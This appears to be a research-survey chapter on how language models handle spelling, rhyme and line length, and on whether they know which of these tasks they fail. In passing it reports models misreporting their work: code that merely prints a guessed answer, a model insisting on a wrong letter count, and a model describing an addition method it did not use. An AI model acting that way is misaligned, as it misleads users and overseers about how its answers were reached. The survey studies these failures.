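Models also learn about pronunciation from text. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe on token vectors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to predict which of 44 speech sounds a word contains. The probe was right about 96% of the time, compared with 42% for the same probe trained on random vectors, so most of the first probe's success came from what the model had learned.

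They then changed the vowel. The probe gave them a direction for each sound, and they altered the vector E of a word before asking the model for rhymes:

$$E' = E + c\,(\mu - \xi)$$

Here ξ is the direction for the word's actual vowel, μ is the direction for the vowel that replaces it, and c is the strength of the change. For "leet", ξ was the direction for the vowel of "see" and μ the direction for the vowel of "bed". As c increased, the model stopped suggesting words with the "see" vowel and started suggesting words with the "bed" vowel. The model therefore uses these directions when it rhymes.

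Activation patching also showed that one attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, mattered far more than any other. It copied information about the word's sound to the position where the model was about to write a rhyme. For "clean", it promoted similar-sounding tokens even in other scripts, including a Hindi token pronounced "een".

McLaughlin and colleagues inspected 100 attempts by hand. The head promoted tokens that sounded like the target in 80 of them, and in 55 of those 80 the model had a correct rhyme among its top ten candidates. In the 20 attempts where the head failed, the model had no correct rhyme in its top ten. So the model needed the sound information to find a rhyme, but often failed to find one even with that information.

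Liao and Shi found that information about sound is usually easiest to read well before the last layer. In Llama 3.1, a linear probe for the number of syllables in a word had an R² of 0.18 before the first layer, 0.71 a fifth of the way through and 0.62 at the end. The early rise probably comes partly from words with several tokens, since the last token can't reflect the earlier ones until the first layers combine them. The later fall is one reason to think a model's answers may understate what it has learned about sound.

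A model also needs something like pronunciation to choose between "a" and "an". Spelling is a good guide but fails for "an hour" and "a university". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a probe only on words where spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on the exceptions. In the three small models they studied, the probe correctly classified 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 exceptions.

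Kim and Lee then created 500 artificial token vectors that resembled those of real words but belonged to none. Changing only the part along the probe's direction switched the model's preference from "a" to "an". The model writes the article before the noun, so it must also predict the noun. When they changed the same property in the model's internal prediction of the next word, they reversed 84% to 90% of its choices at the most effective layers.

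Kim and Lee labeled words by whether they follow "a" or "an" in Wikipedia, so the direction they interpret as information about sound could simply encode which article a word takes. A model could learn that "hour" takes "an" by reading "an hour" many times, without learning that the h is silent.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A model writing a rhyming line can choose the rhyme word before it starts the line or when it reaches the end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea or word. They then tested their findings by changing those features in the real model.

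In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it" and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. When they also added a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", but only if they made the change at the line break. Across a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

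The added word could override the rhyme. After a line ending in "Claude", Haiku wrote one about trying to be "helpful and green". The experiment is therefore good evidence that Haiku can build a line toward a chosen word, but it doesn't show how often Haiku plans rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method may have missed some.

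Other models don't necessarily work this way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and activation patching to study the same task in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than probes at later positions. They then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of lines to the other rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but almost none in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

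Those two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't use it there. They used the information at the last word of the first line instead, and replacing the vector at that word did change the rhyme. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the main comparison, so the 63% is imprecise, but the difference from almost zero is clear. This is the best example here of a probe finding information that a model doesn't use.

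*What's the plan?* found that researchers can change the rhyme many models produce by adding a direction to their internal vectors. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter standard for planning, which requires the planned word to also influence the words leading up to it. Models often identified a rhyme in advance, but by this standard even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

### The length of a line

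A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to break the line before a word that won't fit, so it needs a count of the characters in the line so far. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could break lines this way for widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually after seeing two or three lines.

Several attention heads together estimate the number of characters so far in the current line. They start by counting about four characters for each token since the last line break, then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. A linear probe could predict the character count with an R² of 0.985, but a different set of probes at the same early stage was typically off by about five characters. That error is small in a line of 150 characters, but counting the r's in "strawberry" requires an exact answer.

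Haiku uses this estimate. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the vectors that contained it, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. They could also change whether Haiku broke the line by replacing the estimate with one for a different count. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned the same task. Removing the count had no effect early in training, but the model later came to depend on it.

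Gurnee and colleagues also inserted "@@", which marks a new starting point in lists of changes to computer code, into a line of prose without changing the line's length. Some attention heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the last line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the next line break reliably. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

### Could a model detect its own gaps?

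Models store a lot about spelling, sound and length, even though their input isn't split into letters. Some of this information is incomplete or approximate, and some of it doesn't influence the answer.

A model could warn users about its mistakes only if something inside it differed between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. Such a difference exists when the middle layers contain the correct count but the model gives another number, and a probe might be able to flag it. For the model to give the warning itself, the mismatch would also have to affect what it writes, which none of these experiments tested.

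A model that uses "an" correctly may still be unable to answer questions about pronunciation. Kim and Lee asked their models whether an artificial noun began with a vowel sound or a consonant sound. Changing the direction that had controlled the choice between "a" and "an" had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. If the direction represents sound, the models used it for writing but not for answering questions about pronunciation. If it represents only whether a noun takes "an", the models had learned to choose the article without learning much about the sound. These were small models, and larger ones may better connect the choice of article with pronunciation.

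Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition through different processes. A model's explanation of how it counted letters could be wrong for the same reason.

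But the "@@" trick also worked when Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Haiku probably answers such questions using some of the same mechanisms it uses to break lines.

A model may also have learned from its training text that language models can't see letters, and repeat this when someone asks. The user couldn't tell from that answer whether the model can spell a particular word.

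## What spelling out and running code achieve

A model that has learned a word's spelling but answers too quickly to use it can write out the letters and count them as it goes, or run a program to count them. Both methods work well on ordinary words, but the model still has to write the letters or copy the text into the program correctly, and recognize that the question needs more than a quick answer.

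### Writing out the letters

Suppose a user asks how many s's are in "assessment". The model can go through the word letter by letter, writing down each letter's position and the number of s's so far. Each column here is one step:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | s | s | e | s | s | m | e | n | t |
| s's so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

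At each step the model only has to recall the next letter and add one to the count if it is an s. The last number, 4, is the answer. The positions also give the length of the word and the place of every letter, which are harder for models to work out than a count.

The letters still come from what the model has learned about the word's spelling. If it writes the common misspelling "assesment", it will count three s's instead of the four in "assessment", and the position numbers won't reveal the mistake because they will run from 1 to 9 without a gap. In long or unfamiliar strings the model may skip a letter, as GPT-4o mini did with random strings. It may also silently correct a typo that the user wanted it to count.

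Joining the letters back together is a partial check. "Assesment" and "assessment" consist of different tokens, so the model may detect the difference. But it may also default to the usual word when it joins the letters.

Breaking a word down correctly doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* quotes a conversation in which ChatGPT found one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them to get three, and then insisted that "strawberry" had only two.

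### Passing the word to a program

In Python, the whole count takes one line:

```python
"assessment".lower().count("s")
```

The result is 4. The `lower()` call makes capitals lowercase, because Python otherwise treats "S" and "s" as different characters. The program works on the characters themselves, so the way a tokenizer would split the word doesn't affect the result.

The model still has to write the word between the quotation marks. Copying a word is easier than spelling it, because the model can often reproduce the tokens without recalling their letters. But the opening quotation mark can change how the word is split into tokens. Common words appear often in training data with both splits, so models should rarely miscopy them. Typos and unusual names are riskier. If the user typed "strawbery", which has two r's, and the model writes "strawberry" in the code, the program will return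 3. The user may then trust the wrong answer more because a program produced it.

Copying a long document into code also takes about as many tokens as the document itself, and gives the model many chances to miscopy a word. The assistant's software can avoid this by giving the program direct access to the user's message or file.

In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) tested models on Letters, a task in which the model must say how often a letter occurs in a long word and at which positions. They tried asking the question alone, telling the model to answer in text or in code, and giving it OpenAI's code interpreter, which lets the model decide whether to run a program.

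| Model | Plain question | Told to use text | Told to use code | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 78% | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 44% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 9% | 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1% | 3% | 82% | – |

Four of the five models were always right when told to use code, as were Xu and Ma's models. Copying single words was evidently not much of a problem. Mixtral's accuracy rose to 95% when it analyzed the question before writing the program.

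With the code interpreter, GPT-4o mini ran code every time and was still wrong on 13% of the questions. GPT-3.5 ran code and was wrong on 21%, even though both models had shown that they could write a correct program for this task. One difference is that with the instruction to use code, the program's output was the answer, while with the code interpreter, the model read the output and then wrote the answer itself, and may have made mistakes in that step.

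A model can also write code that restates its guess instead of computing the answer. Chen and colleagues found such code in a different task, where models had to combine four numbers to make 24. For counting letters, the equivalent would be `print(2)`.

Reasoning in words was less reliable on this task. In *CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 61% of the Letters questions without code and DeepSeek-R1 solved 52%. GPT-4o did better by reasoning when Xu and Ma tested it, but the words in their test were mostly shorter and the questions didn't ask for the letters' positions.

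### Reasoning on practical tasks

Many ordinary tasks depend on individual characters, though few people need to count the r's in a word. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, January 2026) tested nine models on 1,700 questions from ten such tasks. The questions required only simple logic, so that most errors would come from misreading or miswriting characters.

The table compares two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, with their non-reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4. For tasks with several parts, it shows results for one part.

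| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out a text from keystrokes with backspaces | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Write and read Morse and Caesar ciphers | 30% | 43% | 25% | 40% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 77% | 85% | 32% | 97% |
| Restore text written with lookalike characters | 70% | 77% | 79% | 91% |
| Mask card, phone and ID numbers | 54% | 96% | 59% | 98% |
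| Align the columns of a table | 41% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Find a path in a tree drawn with text | 93% | 99% | 27% | 97% |
| Read a game map made of characters | 79% | 99% | 48% | 98% |
| Spot a diagonal five-in-a-row on a board | 30% | 81% | 34% | 94% |
| Find differences between two grids of symbols (F1) | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The reasoning models did better on almost everything. DeepSeek-R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them shows the effect of reasoning more clearly than comparing GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are two years apart. Hou and colleagues observed R1 breaking tokens into single characters before working on them.

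In the first task, a model might receive "c", "a", "x", a backspace and "t", and should answer "cat". GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 failed every time, although they scored 90% and 86% on the opposite task, writing a word as it appears keystroke by keystroke. Over both keystroke tasks, GPT-4 wrote an average of 22 tokens per answer and GPT-5 wrote 1,011. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 21 and R1 averaged 2,102, whereas a short program could do the same job exactly.

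Some low scores understate how close the answers were. On ciphers, GPT-5 got only 40% of the answers exactly right, but its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones. A single wrong character in a long message counts as a failure. Aligning a table is a more persistent problem, since the model has to pad each cell with the right number of spaces and tokenizers often merge several spaces into one token. R1 did worse than V3 on this task. However, the scoring requires the same formatting as the answer key, so it may mark some properly aligned tables wrong.

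It can be hard to tell whether tokenization caused an error. For example, GPT-4 had to mask 18-digit ID numbers, leaving only the first six and last two digits visible. In one text with five of these numbers, it left four or five digits visible at the end of each. Hou and colleagues classify this as a tokenization error, but GPT-4 may have applied the wrong rule, because the same prompt said to keep the last four digits of credit card numbers visible.

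### When more reasoning stops helping

Hou and colleagues also ran OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini with low and high reasoning budgets. The numbers in brackets are the average tokens per answer.

| Task | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal five-in-a-row | 42% (2,310) | 97% (15,259) |
| Aligned tables | 34% (2,436) | 59% (23,276) |
| Ciphers | 14% (3,404) | 38% (24,118) |
| Lookalike characters | 20% (619) | 47% (3,325) |
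| Masked numbers | 86% (895) | 88% (3,563) |

The higher budget greatly improved results on the board game. On masking, it quadrupled the number of tokens but raised the score by only two percentage points. Even with the high budget, o4-mini restored fewer texts containing lookalike characters than GPT-4, which used a tenth as many tokens.

To test whether reasoning can become too long, the researchers controlled its length in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model had to convert short biological sequences using a set number of reasoning tokens, from 256 to 16,384. The software added "Wait" to keep the model going if it tried to stop early, and cut it off if it went over. Its answers got closer to the correct ones up to about 2,048 tokens, as it began to double-check its work, and then got worse as further reasoning led it to make mistakes.

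This result comes from one small model on one task, and the model got no answers exactly right on the main version of that task. The model was also forced to continue after it had finished, which is different from letting it reason for longer when it needs to. The result is a reason to stop once the answer has been checked, but it doesn't show that 2,048 tokens is a general limit, since o4-mini used more than that on several tasks and benefited.

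Smaller models gained less from reasoning. All four models with 7 or 32 billion parameters scored 0% on the backspace task, including two trained to reason. The reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model read 69% of one set of game maps correctly, compared with 37% for the ordinary version. However, it restored only 1% of the texts with lookalike characters, while the ordinary version restored 12%.

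Hou and colleagues looked for an explanation in one of the small models, Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained linear probes to predict how often each character occurs in a string, using the vector at the string's last token. These probes did much better than the same probes trained on shuffled labels. The amount of information about characters rose sharply in the first two or three layers. The model had more of this information for ordinary words and strings of symbols than for words with lookalike characters, and least for random letters.

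That order fits the models' trouble with unfamiliar text, but the symbol strings used fewer different characters than the random letters, so the comparison isn't quite even. String length may also explain part of the result, as with earlier letter probes.

### Looking up sounds

No line of Python can count syllables from letters alone, so a program needs information about pronunciation. A common source is CMUdict, a free dictionary from Carnegie Mellon University with North American pronunciations of more than 130,000 words. Its entry for "strawberry" is:

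```
S T R AO1 B EH2 R IY0
```

Each vowel sound has a digit for its stress, with 1 for main stress, 2 for secondary stress and 0 for none. A program can count syllables by counting these digits. To check a rhyme, it compares the sounds from the last stressed vowel onward. "Tough" (T AH1 F) and "stuff" (S T AH1 F) rhyme because both end in AH1 F.

Some words, such as "read" and "fire", have several entries in the dictionary. A language model can usually tell from the sentence which "read" is meant, so it makes sense for the model to choose the entry and the dictionary to supply the sounds. However, the sentence doesn't determine which entry to use for "fire".

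The dictionary lacks many names and new words. A program can guess their pronunciation from the spelling, but the software in PhonologyBench often got rare words wrong. Even when a name is listed, the person who has it may pronounce it differently. The dictionary also doesn't cover a British poet's accent.

Stress in a line of verse also depends on the neighboring words. CMUdict marks "shall", "I" and "thee" as stressed, but of the three, only "I" is stressed in the usual meter of "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A dictionary can therefore settle most syllable counts and many rhymes in a given accent, but scansion still requires judgment.

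### Whether models use tools unprompted

The post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* reports that ChatGPT gave the right answer in 2024 when told to write and run a program. The post also points out that this only helps users who already know that the model is likely to fail.

In the 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o ran code for 90% of the Letters questions when it wasn't told whether to. It answered the other 10% directly and got half of them wrong. When multiplying, it answered directly if the numbers were small and ran code if they were very large. It made its mistakes on numbers in between, which were too large for it to multiply reliably without code, but it still didn't use code. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at smaller numbers and made no mistakes.

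Newer studies, mostly of arithmetic, factual questions and similar tasks, find that models make needless tool calls and miss necessary ones. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had each of four small models answer every question ten times without a tool. They counted a tool as necessary for a model on a question if the model got at least one of the ten answers wrong. Then they offered the model a calculator or a search engine and recorded what it did.

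| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Facts: needless calls | Facts: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The percentages are shares of all questions. Under this strict standard, a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool, so some missed calls would have done no harm. But the models clearly don't all err in the same direction. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often and the search engine slightly too little.

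Larger models have the same problem. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked GPT-5.5 to describe people, places and other things from real chat logs, and let it decide when to search the web. It searched 32% of the time and scored 0.85 out of 1, the same as when it never searched. Searching every time gave 0.86. Searching only where that improved the answer would have given 0.94, but no model could reach that figure in practice, because it comes from picking the better of two answers afterward and so partly reflects luck.

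A model may also call a tool right after saying that it doesn't need one. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models tasks that the researchers considered doable without tools, such as translation and summarizing. When asked which tools it needed, GPT-5.5 correctly said none for 68% of the tasks, but it used no tools on only 33% of the tasks when it did them. Small models can be much worse. The Tamil model in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that didn't need one, and one of those calls was a Wikipedia search for "hi".

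Training may encourage models to overuse tools. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) finds that models underestimate their own knowledge, and that rewarding only correct final answers makes the overuse worse. Such a reward doesn't penalize needless calls. But *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long office-style tasks, finds that models sometimes failed to make full use of their tools unless the instructions explained in detail how and when to use them.

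Telling models to call tools less often is a crude remedy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the warning "expensive, use sparingly" also suppressed necessary calls. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 83% to 48%. It wrote that it would call a tool, then didn't produce a valid call.

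The models' internal states were more informative. Sun and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict, before the model began its answer, whether it would fail without a tool. Given one task the model would fail and one it would solve, the probe rated the first as more likely to fail 89% to 96% of the time. When the researchers used the probe to choose an opening sentence for each answer, such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that most of the mismatches arose because the models didn't act on information, already in their internal states, about whether they needed a tool.

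This might not work as well for letters. A probe can learn that very large numbers or obscure names make a question hard, but "How many r's are in strawberry?" looks easy. If people judge which tool calls are needless by how simple the task seems to them, reducing those calls could make letter mistakes more common. Cheng and colleagues' definition avoids this by counting a tool as necessary whenever the model can't answer reliably without it.

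## Whether models know which of these tasks they fail

An assistant that miscounts the syllables in 40 lines out of 100 would be much less of a problem if it were unsure about those 40 and confident about the rest, because users would know which counts to check. A self-report is a model's statement of how likely it is to get a task right, and researchers score it by comparing it with how well the model does.

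### Scoring a self-report

Suppose a model counts the syllables in 100 lines and gets 60 right. Before each line it also states a probability that it will be right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here cᵢ is the stated confidence for line i, and yᵢ is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If the stated confidence is always 90%, it is off by 0.1 on the 60 lines the model gets right and by 0.9 on the other 40, so the score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If the stated confidence is always 60%, the score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

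The model that always assigns 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong ones. Suppose half the lines are easy and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 25% right. Its overall accuracy is still 60%, but if it assigns 95% confidence to its answers on the easy lines and 25% on the hard ones, its Brier score falls to about 0.12.

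The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model scores 0.5 if its stated confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, and 1 if every right answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

| What the model claims | Brier score | AUROC |
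|---|---|---|
| 90% on every line | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on every line | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on easy lines, 80% on hard ones | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 95% on easy lines, 25% on hard ones | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The model in the third row separates easy from hard lines as well as the one in the last row, but it is so overconfident that its Brier score is worse than if it had given 60% every time. A program could correct this overconfidence by learning from past results that the model's "80%" really means 25%. If a model gives 60% for every line, though, no program could use those numbers to tell which lines are hard.

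Scores also need a baseline. A model that gets 95% of its letter counts right can report 95% confidence every time and get a Brier score of 0.05, which looks excellent. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, therefore measure how much a model's self-reports improve on a dummy predictor based only on the model's average behavior. In the syllable example, the dummy always predicts 60% and scores 0.24, so only a score below 0.24 shows that the model's self-reports contain information about particular lines.

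### Little direct evidence on letters and sounds

It's hard to find a published study that compares models' own estimates of how likely they are to count letters or syllables correctly with their actual results. The closest evidence comes from small observations. DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong guesses about "DEEPSEEK" and GPT-5's insistence on a wrong count for "blueberry" suggest overconfidence, but neither model stated a probability.

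The Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves, includes a task called Predict Tokens, in which a model predicts tokens of its own output. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 0.26 on this task, and 0.41 after training on predicting its own behavior. A model could do well on the task without knowing how often it miscounts the letters in a token.

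The larger studies of self-reports use programming tasks, exam questions and images. What they imply about letters and sounds is an inference.

### Confidence before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 Python programming tasks and, in separate prompts, to attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

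The researchers switched off reasoning for this experiment because a reasoning model can solve a short task in its chain of thought before it gives a probability. It is then judging an answer it already has instead of predicting whether it will succeed.

They also tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine work contracts in a row, and the experiment covered 512 such sequences. For each contract it accepted, the model earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if the program failed. The model could fulfil about half the contracts, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out.

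By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time. Its profit rose because it turned down the contracts it was least sure of. It had some ability from the start to recognize which contracts it could fulfil, and that ability didn't improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. Even after nine contracts, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

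Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices fitted their stated probabilities of success well, but those probabilities were inaccurate. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents from a contract, so it should accept. If its real chance is 50%, it will earn nothing on average.

If the same holds for letters, telling an assistant to run code "when unsure" won't prevent many errors, because it will be sure of its wrong answers. Letting it work longer before asking how confident it is may not help either. In a third experiment, on 499 software problems that took many steps, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on those they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

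### Compared with people

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, up to GPT-5, with 36 engineers, PhD students and high-school students. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18.1% in what the paper calls metacognition and by 50.6% in self-awareness.

These figures are weaker evidence about confidence than they seem. The metacognition score averages the model's results on three tasks: calibration on hard questions, listing the facts it used to solve a problem, and rating itself in a questionnaire. A model can get full marks for calibration by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. Only two of the four self-awareness tasks could be given to people. One was recognizing their own writing, on which people scored 100%, so much of the 50.6% gap may come from a skill unrelated to predicting mistakes.

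### Learning from unreliable feedback

An assistant could in principle learn from its users that it is bad at counting syllables. But users often don't notice a mistake, and sometimes they "correct" a right answer. In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 18 models that answered exam questions in 20 subjects, 50 per session. A simulated user with expertise in only three subjects reacted to each answer. The models then had to estimate their own accuracy in each subject.

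The table shows the results for five models. The last two columns give the average size of the error in each model's estimates, in percentage points, before and after it read the record of questions and reactions.

| Model | Actual accuracy | Average bias before feedback | Error before feedback | Error after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 | 33.0 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
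| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 | 25.8 | 29.4 |
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | −3.4 | 9.6 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 | 68.4 | 58.6 |

Reading the record made the estimates worse for 15 of the 18 models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimate was one of the three that improved, but the model had first estimated its accuracy at about 25%, the score expected from random guessing on these four-option questions.

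Missing feedback caused more error than wrong feedback. When Yin and colleagues pooled each model's sessions and counted the positive and negative reactions, their estimates were off by 15 points on average. Correcting all the wrong reactions reduced the average error to 11 points, and the rest disappeared only when every answer had a correct label. This matters for letters and syllables because most people don't count the syllables in a poem they asked for.

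When the prompt contained their accuracy in each subject, all 18 models repeated it exactly. A developer who has measured how often a model miscounts syllables could therefore put that figure in the model's instructions instead of relying on the model to work it out.

The users in this study were simulated, and real people may give more useful reactions, or fewer.

### Difficulty that all models share

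A model could predict its failures fairly well just by knowing what is hard for language models in general. For example, anyone who has read about the problem could guess that letters are harder to count in longer words. Two studies tried to separate this general knowledge from a model's knowledge of itself.

The study closest to letters is about images. A model may misread small print in a picture with nothing in its input to reveal the mistake, much as it may misjudge letters hidden inside a token. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual question. The open models predicted 84% on average and achieved 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, predicted 18 points less than it achieved.

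The models were especially bad at predicting which tasks would be hard for them. For each pair of tasks, the researchers checked whether a model had given the lower prediction to the one it did worse on. The open models did so for 52% of pairs, barely better than chance, while the other models' average accuracy on each task identified the harder one for 94%. Even a model that predicts its overall accuracy well can misjudge which tasks are hard. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% overall and got 87%, but its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, where it got 94%.

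So in this study, other models' results were the best guide to a model's weaknesses. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, reached a similar conclusion about text. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions in six areas, including general knowledge, law and mathematics. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model was confident and another wasn't, the confident one was hardly more likely to be right than its overall success rate would suggest. A Claude model's self-assessment matched Gemini's performance about as well as its own.

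Moran and Whiting read the chains of thought and found that mathematics only looked like an exception, because the reasoning models were trying to solve the problems before they answered the question about confidence.

General knowledge about what is hard for language models may be less useful for letter tasks, because models with different tokenizers may misspell different words. ChatGPT had trouble with "riedenheit", for example, while Gemini didn't. If such differences are common, a model that relies on this general knowledge will fail to predict some of its own errors.

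The probabilities a model assigns to the tokens of its answers contain some information about its own weaknesses. When Kim and Moon averaged these over five questions of each kind, without telling the model whether it was right, the averages followed its particular strengths and weaknesses better than its predictions did. After removing the difficulty that all models share, they found a correlation of 0.26 for the averages and 0.12 for the predictions. Asking the model for its confidence right after each answer gave only 0.13. These correlations are weak, and nobody seems to have tried the method on letters.

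### Predicting oneself better than another model can

Binder and colleagues propose a stricter criterion for self-knowledge. They train models A and B on the same examples of A's behavior, then ask both to predict what A will do in new situations. If A predicts better, even though B may be the stronger model, A is probably using information about itself that B can't get from the examples.

In one task, the models had to predict the second character of their own output. In the paper's example, the model would continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", so when asked in a separate conversation for the second character of its continuation, it should answer "i". The model can't write anything down first, so it has to predict the word and also get its spelling right. A wrong answer could come from either step.

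Before training, GPT-4o got 32.6% of these predictions right, about what it would get by always giving the most common answer for each type of question. After training, it got 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. This is good evidence that models can have an advantage in predicting themselves, but the advantage appeared after special training and on simple tasks. The models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as a story.

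Other researchers disagree about what such results mean. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reexamined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal states. Simple classifiers that received only the input did as well as the models, so the models may not have needed access to their internal states. A model that lowers its confidence on letter tasks as words get longer would seem to know its own limits, but a one-line program could produce the same pattern by counting characters.

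*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) finds no sign that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, but it compares the model with another that has nearly identical knowledge, which makes such an advantage harder to show. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own behavior, though this doesn't carry over easily between tasks.

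A user deciding whether to trust a syllable count can use any accurate warning, whether it comes from introspection or from a rule about long words. The criterion helps in choosing where to get that warning. If another model or a table of measured error rates predicts the mistakes just as well, there's no reason to rely on the assistant's own opinion.

### "I can't count letters"

When a model states that it can't count letters, it may be repeating claims about language models from its training data. Web pages that discuss the strawberry question often explain tokens too, so a model trained on them can reproduce the explanation fluently without any information about how often it miscounts.

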